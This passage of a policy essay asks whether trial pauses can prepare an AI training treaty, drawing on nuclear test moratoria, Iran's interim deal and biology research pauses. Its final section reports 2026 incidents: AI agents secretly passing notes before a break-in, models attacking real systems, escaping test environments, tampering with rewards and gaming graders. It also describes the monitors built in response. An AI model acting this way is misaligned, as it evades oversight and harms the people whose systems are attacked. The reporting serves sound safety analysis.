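The extension also reflected American and Russian influence, not simply 25 years of experience with the treaty. According to Selezneva (2025), in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, the two countries worked together to win votes through persuasion, pressure and sometimes blackmail. *A Subtle Call to Greatness* goes further and argues that American dominance after the Cold War made it possible to entrench an arrangement that many countries considered unjust. Countries may still have learned something from the trial period, but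 both accounts make it hard to say how much it contributed to the extension.

The end date mattered too. An expert in the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) thinks a single fixed extension would have been "a death sentence", because the treaty would have expired after 10 or 25 years. Making it permanent removed that danger, but dissatisfied members lost the leverage of possibly refusing to renew. Members still meet at review conferences, but the treaty remains in force when one fails. *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) reports that the latest one did fail.

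### Testing the inspectors

It is easier to test whether monitoring works than whether the parties are sincere, as long as the parties do more than wait for violations. A report of no violations may mean that everyone complied, or that the inspectors saw very little, as in North Korea after 1953.

The parties could instead stage violations. Each would secretly start a few harmless runs that break the rules, leave a record of them in sealed envelopes with a neutral third party, and see how many the other side's inspectors found and how quickly. This would give direct but rough estimates of $d$ and $k$. If inspectors found 8 out of 10 staged runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would be about 44% to 97%. With 40 out of 50, it would still be about 66% to 90%. A government determined to cheat would also hide its runs better than participants in an exercise, so the detection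 rate for serious violations would probably be lower.

These estimates would be useful even if nobody's intentions became clearer. A and its partner might distrust each other completely and still agree that a six-month lag is too long for a treaty and that a one-month lag might be short enough. Monitoring can also be useful in an agreement that fails. Peh and Park, in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that people who cite North Korea's bomb as evidence of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's failure overlook the treaty's role in detecting cheating.

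A trial would also expose unclear rules. Some scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, think that most treaty violations come from ambiguous terms, limited administrative capacity or changed conditions, and seldom from deliberate defiance. If they are right, six weeks of arguing about what counts as a training run might be the most useful part of the trial.

### Easy promises are easy to keep

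Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, think others draw too much comfort from how often governments keep their treaties. They argue that governments mostly keep their treaties because they mostly sign ones that are easy to keep. Their analogy is a school board member who listens to two orchestras, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75%, and finds that both make very few mistakes. The member concludes that rehearsals are useless, without considering that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

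The member should have checked how difficult the pieces were. Downs and colleagues call a treaty's difficulty its *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. Their examples include the American–Soviet agreement of 1972, which froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers at roughly the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and several signatories built ships well over their declared size.

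They also calculate how much punishment a tariff agreement would need. In their model, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% tariff cut. A cut of about 37% requires the threat of permanent retaliation, and no threat of retaliation can sustain a deeper cut. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but as cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of cooperation.

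The objection applies directly to a training pause. The pause's depth is the training that companies would otherwise have done in those six weeks, which could be close to nothing if they were between runs. Proponents can reply that the parties could time the pause to interrupt training, such as a run that each company had already scheduled and paid for. That would make the trial more informative but harder to agree on.

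A better reply may be to raise the penalties along with the demands. Downs and colleagues themselves point to world trade, where deeper agreements came with faster and more automatic ways of authorising retaliation. They acknowledge exceptions such as the arms cuts around the end of the Cold War, which were deep despite little enforcement. But they note that the Soviet political system was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the agreements.

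### Honest partners who later cheat

Even a perfect test of a state's present intentions would leave what political scientists call a commitment problem. In a 1995 article, Fearon argued that states can fail to make peace even when they know everything about each other. A state that expects to grow stronger can't commit itself now to not using that strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

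In Fearon's later model of bargaining and enforcement, no state is dishonest, and each keeps the agreement when doing so benefits it and breaks it otherwise. Suppose that $\delta$ is 0.95 a month and the detection lag is six months. A government will sincerely keep a pause when $T$ is 5. If two years of better algorithms raise $T$ to 20, the same government will find cheating worthwhile. It passed the trial honestly, and a longer or stricter trial at the old payoffs would have given the same result.

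Other arrangements may reduce this problem, though trust-building can't solve it. Schelling noted that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless to both. The equivalent for AI might be to hold the chips where neither government can quickly seize them, which lowers $T$, or to shorten the lag so much that a cheat would gain very little. A trial could show whether such arrangements work. This is arguably a better use of a trial than judging anyone's character, because the results would still matter after a change of government.

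### What a trial uses up

The claim that a failed trial does little harm is probably the weakest of the five. A legislature that has just approved a pause may feel that it has dealt with the problem, and the people who fought for the pause may have used up their political influence. If the pause then collapses, opponents of a treaty will have a strong argument, and a second attempt may be years away, as it often is when an early ceasefire fails in a civil war.

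It isn't clear, however, that the political will used for a trial could have gone into a treaty instead, just as it isn't clear that Israel and Hamas could have settled everything in January 2025. Some failed measures also do good while they last. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Dmitry Stefanovich argues that Russia's moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles, which has since ended, somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. A pause that gave alignment researchers two more months might be worthwhile even if nobody learned anything about anyone's intentions.

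A trial can also give a cheat time to prepare. A government could spend the six weeks moving chips to places the inspectors don't know about, and watching which records they ask for and which buildings they skip. If the treaty then relied on the same methods, the trial would have reduced $d$ under the treaty. The parties could limit the damage by exchanging inventories of their chips and data centres before the pause began, so that later inspectors could look for anything missing. They could also hold back some methods for the treaty, but those methods would then be untested.

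## Earlier trial pauses in nuclear policy and biology

From late 1958, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union spent part of that time secretly preparing a large series of tests, and in the autumn of 1961 it exploded more than 40 weapons in two months. Later pauses in nuclear testing, uranium enrichment and risky biology mostly went better, sometimes because the parties had better inspectors and sometimes because they had less to lose by stopping.

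### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The three nuclear powers carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), and people in many countries feared the radioactive fallout. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. President Dwight Eisenhower first wanted to know whether violations could be detected. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or how to decide whether an inspection was necessary.

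The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the other two did the same. All three then rushed to test before the deadline. The United States carried out 37 tests in seven weeks, some of them very small. Violence in civil wars also tends to rise in the two weeks before a ceasefire, and the deadline was clearly the reason for the rise in nuclear tests.

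The moratorium consisted only of parallel announcements. Nobody built the control posts or carried out inspections. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended it to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union announced that it would not test unless another country did first, as Time reported. Two days before the extension ran out, Eisenhower (1959) declared in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States was free to resume testing, but he promised to announce any tests in advance. He also said that American weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue.

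France had never joined the pause. It exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Read literally, the Soviet promise lapsed with the first French test. But the three powers refrained from testing for another year and a half, with no inspections and almost no remaining commitments. Schelling's reason probably explains this, that each expected the others to follow.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing with a series that included the largest bomb ever exploded. President John F. Kennedy said in *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962) that it had been preparing in secret for many months. *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (U.S. State Department, 1961), an intelligence estimate written within a week of the first test, describes these preparations as contingent and dates the decision to test to late July.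 The Soviet military wanted to test weapons for missile defence, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to look tough in the crisis over Berlin. That spring, Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume first. The preparations may therefore have begun as a precaution, and they don't show that the Soviet Union joined the moratorium in bad faith.

Kennedy said the United States had looked into staying permanently ready to test and found it impossible, because top scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never happen. A pause was therefore less of a disadvantage to the government that could order its scientists to stand by and keep quiet about it.

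Kennedy resolved "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". But inspectors might not have saved the moratorium that Soviet tests ended in 1961. The negotiators in Geneva were designing a system to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, while the Soviet tests were mostly in the open air and impossible to miss. The Soviet Union had hidden its preparations, which seismometers would not have detected. Inspectors of an AI pause who looked only for forbidden training runs could similarly miss a developer preparing to start an enormous run on the first day after the pause.

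### The ban that needed no inspectors

The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union did, and atmospheric tests in April 1962. The four nuclear powers carried out 178 tests that year, a record (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The collapse of the moratorium also made American negotiators warier. In November 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused to promise that the United States would hold off testing until there was a treaty, because the Soviets had broken the moratorium (U.S. State Department, *Summary of Print Volume VII*).

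Talks on a complete ban got stuck on the number of inspections. The Americans at first wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, enough to sample about a fifth of the unidentified seismic events there. They later treated eight to ten as sufficient, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviets usually offered two or three, and sometimes none. Part of the American caution came from new data suggesting that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought. Burr and Montford note that this turned out to be wrong. Khrushchev's objection was harder to meet. He later wrote that inspectors would have found out how weak the Soviet Union was.

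In June 1963 Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Fifteen months earlier he had ruled out another uninspected moratorium, but this one covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Three weeks after Kennedy's promise, Khrushchev accepted a treaty that would ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators finished it in ten days. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that the treaty has no end date, and it has remained in force since the Soviet Union dissolved.

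The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. Kennedy won the support of America's military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, which continued for three more decades. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty reduced the pressure for a complete ban, because the public could no longer see the explosions. A first AI agreement that limited only the most easily detected training could have the same effect.

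The years of talks held under the moratorium clarified both sides' positions, which helps explain why ten days of negotiation were enough in 1963. But the moratorium was not the only influence, since the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments and the record testing had brought public anger over fallout to a peak. The pause's failure did not prevent a treaty. It may have made a complete ban harder to get, although Khrushchev's fear of inspectors predated the moratorium.

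### The moratoria of the early 1990s

The next pauses in nuclear testing began as the Cold War ended. Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year Soviet moratorium in October 1991, France stopped testing in April 1992, and the US Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium that October. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop too. The American law allowed up to 15 further tests before September 1996, but President Bill Clinton never used them. When China tested in October 1993, Clinton ordered preparations for a possible American test but still extended the moratorium.

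These pauses overlapped with negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which started in January 1994. France broke its moratorium in 1995 to carry out six final tests, and China kept testing until July 1996. The Geneva conference couldn't reach the consensus it needed to adopt the treaty, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026).

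Thirty years later, the test ban treaty is still not in force. It has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, according to the organisation that runs its monitoring system (CTBTO, 2026). But it can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Countries have nevertheless carried out fewer than 12 tests since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the preceding half-century. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

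The pause has therefore lasted ten times as long as the one that began in 1958, but probably because countries had to give up much less. By 1992 the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and could maintain its existing weapons without more, and neither it nor Russia was racing to build a new kind of bomb. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that states comply more easily with agreements that require little of them. AI developers in 2026 look more like the nuclear powers of 1958, since all of them expect the next generation of models to be much better.

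Even this easy pause is now under strain. In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly tested a small weapon at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. According to the arms-control project Deep Cuts, American officials think China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The monitoring system recorded two tiny seismic events 12 seconds apart that day. But it can identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more (CTBTO, 2026), and these events were far too small for anyone to determine their cause from the data. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* was also inconclusive. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) denies that there was a test.

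Once the treaty is in force, inspectors could visit the site at short notice. Until then, the United States can't prove its accusation and China can't clear itself. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), thinks others would follow if the United States did so. In September, Russia's foreign ministry called American statements about preparing for tests a threat to the moratorium, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

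The US has also tried to repair the pause in nuclear testing. At the end of September, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026) set off a large chemical explosion under the Nevada desert to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for such visits. If China agreed, the two countries could get some of the treaty's benefits without waiting for seven other governments to ratify it.

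### Testing the instruments without a pause

The test ban's monitoring system works as well as it does partly because scientists rehearsed it for twenty years before there was a treaty. In 1976, following a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War, and the group could do its job without their governments stopping tests or even agreeing that they ever would.

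The group ran three large trials. In the autumn of 1984, 37 countries spent two months exchanging basic readings from 75 seismic stations, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. Such readings leave out much of what an analyst needs to tell a bomb from an earthquake, so in the second trial, in 1991, the participants also exchanged the full recordings. Four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, each worked out a list of events and then had to reconcile their lists, which was slow. For the third trial, which began in January 1995, the group used a single centre near Washington, and much of that system became part of the test ban's monitoring network the following year.

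Trials like these show which data are missing, which procedures are too slow and who can't work with whom, without weakening any party militarily. Earthquakes also gave the seismologists thousands of real events to practise on every year, whereas inspectors of AI training would have to stage their own test events.

A more dramatic trial came in 1988. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons underground. The treaty was still stuck in the US Senate during Ronald Reagan's presidency, amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recalls. The dispute was largely about geology. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield $Y$, in kilotons, from the magnitude $m$ of the seismic waves it sends out:

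$$m = a + b\,\log_{10} Y$$

The constants depend on the rock. For hard rock at the Nevada test site, seismologists have used roughly $a=3.92$ and $b=0.81$. The older, colder rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk carries seismic waves better, and the values there are about 4.45 and 0.75. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to it would get a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American agencies did correct for the difference, but they disagreed about how much to correct, and too small a correction made it look as if the Soviets were breaking the limit.

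The two governments settled on a Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Each team ran a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the scientists could calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortened, without relying on distant seismometers. They could then check the seismic estimates against the result.

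In June 1990 the two countries signed a new verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. Better relations in those years also mattered. But the experiment addressed a specific technical dispute that neither promises nor a clean record could have settled, because the two countries disagreed about what the record was.

Two years earlier, a pause in Soviet testing had already allowed American seismologists to reach the area around Semipalatinsk. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests unilaterally in August 1985 and invited the United States to join. Reagan refused, and American tests continued. During the moratorium, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismic stations near the test site. The United States never joined, and the Soviet Union resumed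 testing in February 1987, after 18 months. But the moratorium did show that the Soviet Union would now let in foreigners with instruments, which Khrushchev had refused to do.

### Iran's six-month freeze

The interim nuclear deal with Iran is probably the closest model for a revocable AI pause. Iran was enriching uranium, or raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs need about 90%, and most of the work of reaching 90% is in the early stages. Iran agreed to the interim deal, called the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on 24 November 2013. It took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months, and the parties could renew it by mutual consent.

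Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%. It diluted half of its roughly 209 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly 20% and turned the rest into oxide, a form less convenient for further enrichment. About 10,000 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were running. Iran could keep these going but not start the others or install more, and it could replace a broken centrifuge only with one of the same type, much like the rule for replacing guns under the Korean armistice. It also agreed not to start a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium.

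In return, Iran received $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue in eight instalments, two of which depended on progress with the dilution. The six powers also suspended some sanctions, including those on petrochemicals, gold and cars. American officials valued the whole package at $6 to 7 billion. The six powers kept the main sanctions on oil and banking, and Iran still could not access about $100 billion of its foreign reserves.

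Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had been visiting the main enrichment plants every week or two. They could now go daily and also see the workshops where Iran made centrifuges. The agency reported every month on whether Iran was doing what it had agreed to do.

Most of the 2013 interim nuclear deal with Iran was easy to undo. Iran still had its centrifuges, and the six powers could reimpose the suspended sanctions. But each side also gave up a little that it couldn't quickly get back. The six powers released frozen Iranian cash, and Iran gave up its 20% enriched uranium. This is roughly what Kydd's theory of costly reassurance would recommend, and neither side would have been much worse off if the talks had failed.

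The talks missed their first deadline, in July 2014, and their second, in November. Each time the parties extended the freeze, with further payments to Iran and a few more steps by Iran. They reached a final agreement on 14 July 2015 and kept the interim terms in place until the new ones took effect in January 2016, so a pause planned for six months lasted almost two years. Both sides still had plenty to trade at each deadline, unlike Israel and Hamas at the end of their 42 days. Iran wanted the oil and banking sanctions lifted, and the six powers wanted Iran to remove most of its centrifuges.

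The one public scare came in November 2014, when Iran fed uranium into a new type of centrifuge at its pilot plant and outside analysts called this a possible violation. The United States raised it with Iran, Iran stopped, and American officials declared the matter closed. Daily inspections and a working channel for complaints kept an ambiguous event from becoming a crisis.

### How the final deal ended

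The final agreement went much further. Iran cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100, cut its enriched uranium by about 98% to 300 kilograms, and agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%. Negotiators designed the limits, which were to last 10 to 15 years, so that Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb. In return, the six powers and the UN lifted most of the nuclear sanctions.

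However, the final nuclear agreement with Iran was not legally a treaty. The US government regarded it as a set of political commitments, and President Barack Obama never sought the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, which he would almost certainly have lost. On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement and reimposed US sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying.

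Iran kept within the main limits for another year and then broke them one at a time. It exceeded the stockpile limit in July 2019 and began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level. That month Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. UN sanctions returned in September, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the 2015 agreement's procedure for restoring them.

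The staging helped produce the agreement. Without a freeze, Iran's programme would have grown throughout the 20 months of talks, and the US Congress would probably have passed new sanctions. Either could have ended the talks. But other developments brought Iran into the negotiations. Sanctions had cut its oil exports by more than half, Iranians had elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who promised a way out of the sanctions, and American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman.

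The staging did not cause the collapse either, with one partial exception. In the interim deal, the six powers accepted that Iran would go on enriching uranium under any final agreement. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the deal a "historic mistake" the day it was signed, and opponents attacked the final agreement for much the same reasons. Iran is unlikely to have signed without that concession, but the concession shows how the terms of a trial can determine the terms of a later agreement.

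The pause was a fairly good test of Iran, because Iran went on to keep the final agreement for more than three years. But it was far better at detecting hidden centrifuges than at predicting a change in US policy. It hardly tested the United States, whose obligations were small and whose next president had played no part in it.

### Two pauses in biology

Biologists have paused their own research without inspectors. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, DNA that researchers join from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria that might escape and infect people.

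The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need stronger containment, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the work in the United States, issued similar guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

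Nobody is known to have broken the 1974 pause. The field was small, its members knew what their rivals were working on, and scientists who wanted to publish had no use for a secret result. The letter also named specific experiments and promised a meeting to decide what came next. The rules that followed were harder to keep because the work had gained commercial value, and a few months' lead was worth much more than in 1974. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the material and repeated the work, but outsiders learned of the breach only months later.

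The second pause concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, in this case making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. An earlier, smaller pause began in January 2012, after two laboratories had made bird flu spread between ferrets. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced that they would voluntarily stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, partly because governments needed more time to review their rules.

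In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked researchers to pause the work it was already funding. The government could enforce this easily because it controlled the grants, but the pause didn't cover privately funded research or research by other countries. The pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted.

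Most of the trouble was over which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover the bat coronavirus experiments the agency was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through the American group EcoHealth Alliance. Critics have disputed that decision ever since, especially after the covid pandemic began in Wuhan. A training run just outside the terms of an AI pause would cause a similar argument.

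During the pause, an advisory board held hearings and commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, which was more than 1,000 pages long. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and replaced it with a system in which a panel reviews the riskiest proposals before they are funded. Only a few proposals went through the system, and many scientists thought it was too narrow and too secretive. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on funding dangerous gain-of-function work until there was a new policy.

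### How much the cases can support

| Pause | Length | Check on compliance | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Nearly 3 years | None agreed | Soviet Union resumed | Record testing, then a partial ban in 1963 |
| Soviet tests, 1985–87 | 18 months | Some foreign seismic stations | Soviet Union resumed | Further talks, no ban |
| Nuclear tests, from the early 1990s | Over 30 years, with exceptions | Global monitoring, no on-site inspections | Still running | 1996 treaty, not in force |
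| Iranian enrichment, 2014–16 | 2 years | Daily inspections | Final agreement | US withdrawal in 2018 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | 7 months | Openness among scientists | Safety rules | Gradual relaxation |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | 3 years | Control of grants | Review system | New pause in 2025 |

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous. Governments and scientists have surely discussed many pauses that never began, and few historians would have written about a pause that collapsed within a week. The definition of success is also unclear. Someone who admires the Iran deal and the unratified test ban could say that four of the six pauses led to worthwhile agreements or rules. Even if the six were a random sample, four successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 22% to 96%.

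These cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. Iran shows that rivals with almost no trust can extend a six-month freeze for two years without either side losing its leverage. The Soviet tests of 1961 show that a rival can secretly prepare to resume testing while keeping a pause. The cases can't isolate the effect of inspections, because the uninspected pause that collapsed was between superpowers during a crisis, while the uninspected pause that held was among a few hundred biologists. The biologists' record is the closest to a controlled comparison, since much the same community kept a pause when little money was at stake and broke a rule three years later, when there was more to gain from work on insulin.

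## The training pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that they had stopped part of their frontier training over safety problems. These were the first publicly acknowledged pauses in frontier training. Both followed incidents in which AI models attacked real computer systems during tests, and each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

### OpenAI's two weeks

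Copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model were mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents had been sharing what they found by leaving one another notes on an internal software server, starting on 12 May. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the company understood what was happening only after a security alert on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first note. A six-week pause that began with the first note would have ended by then, even though the activity was on OpenAI's own servers.

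OpenAI first stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

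A second trigger came on 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Forlini reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face, but a spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". The break-in probably caused the two-week stop, and the finding about Astra probably prolonged some of the restrictions.

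OpenAI used the two weeks to harden its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Before restarting the largest run, it wanted more evidence of alignment from the smaller runs, though it announced no measurable standard for that evidence. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If the hold on the largest run began after the July alert, it lasted less than six weeks.

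The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, uses tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the training or evaluation unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

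OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model rather than updating its weights, and reinforcement learning needs a lot of it because the model has to attempt every task. If the supply of compute is fixed, a 20% overhead leaves about five-sixths of it for the work itself. The overhead continues after the pause, so the safeguards may slow OpenAI down more in the long run than the two-week stop did.

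The other known losses are modest for a company of this size. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million, and OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's release was delayed by some weeks. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra, along with its *Safety overview* (2026), on 3 September, only 16 days after announcing the pause.

### Anthropic's high-risk environments

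Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a pause in "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models". An RL environment is a set of tasks in which a model practises during reinforcement learning, together with the tools it may use and the grader that scores it. Anthropic stopped using some of these environments and did not report stopping the rest of its training. Some headlines made the pause sound broader than it was. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

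Two sets of incidents triggered the pauses. On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real systems three times during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an outside evaluator's test environment was connected by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which the model was allowed to go online.

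Although all of this happened in testing, Anthropic paused training because it suspected that flawed training environments were partly responsible. A model that can earn rewards by cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. To check, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. This is good evidence that flawed environments can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't claim that they were the only cause.

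During the pause, Anthropic built a detector that can spot a model trying to escape its environment. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the detector. Anthropic gave no figure for the cost of the pause.

The company had made a larger but less public pause that spring. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, after finding that its staff were creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning. The post describing the freeze came nearly five months after the freeze began.

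Outsiders were no better informed in August. On the 19th, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause began after the incidents and lasted several weeks, so it had probably started by then. The company may have meant that it didn't need to stop as much as OpenAI had. Even so, reporters comparing the two companies evidently couldn't tell that both had paused.

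Both companies brought in METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR and another group, Redwood Research, published their findings on the Hugging Face break-in two days before OpenAI restarted its largest run. Anthropic resumed most of its training before METR's review began, and later signed an agreement with METR for an initial eight weeks of investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. Outside reviews like these examine how models behaved and how well a company monitors them, not whether it stopped a particular training run.

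### Too little for a ceasefire

For a ceasefire, at least one party must state that it will stop fighting at a specific time. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after the pause had ended, and Anthropic announced its own after most of the work had resumed. Neither company had said in advance what it would not do, so rivals had no commitment to rely on during the pause. OpenAI's largest run is the only partial exception, as it was publicly on hold for ten days.

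Both pauses were also partial, and ceasefire researchers don't count partial measures as ceasefires. The pauses probably overlapped for a while, but neither depended on the other. If one company had restarted early, the other would have had no agreement to withdraw from.

OpenAI also gave no advance warning, which the Hague rules require before fighting resumes. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and told the public on 1 September. A rival that was holding back because of OpenAI's pause would have lost four days. That matters little in a run lasting months, but it would matter a good deal if the rival had agreed to match every step.

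The pauses showed that a large AI company can stop selected training, keep other work going and start again without obvious harm to the business. Training is fairly easy to interrupt because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. In February, for instance, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its graders. It went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, fixed the environments and resumed training.

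Pausing training can be harder organisationally than technically. After the break-in, OpenAI began clarifying when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It would be better to settle who has the authority to stop a run before a pause agreed with China than during one.

But the pauses did not test mutual restraint, because neither company had to keep a promise while a rival gained ground or convince a rival that it had stopped. They are also weak evidence of either company's intentions. Even an insincere company would probably have paused, because a company whose models have just broken into other people's computers has selfish reasons to fix the problem first. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, as Nolan notes, and another break-in would have come at a very bad time.

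### Not releasing a model is different

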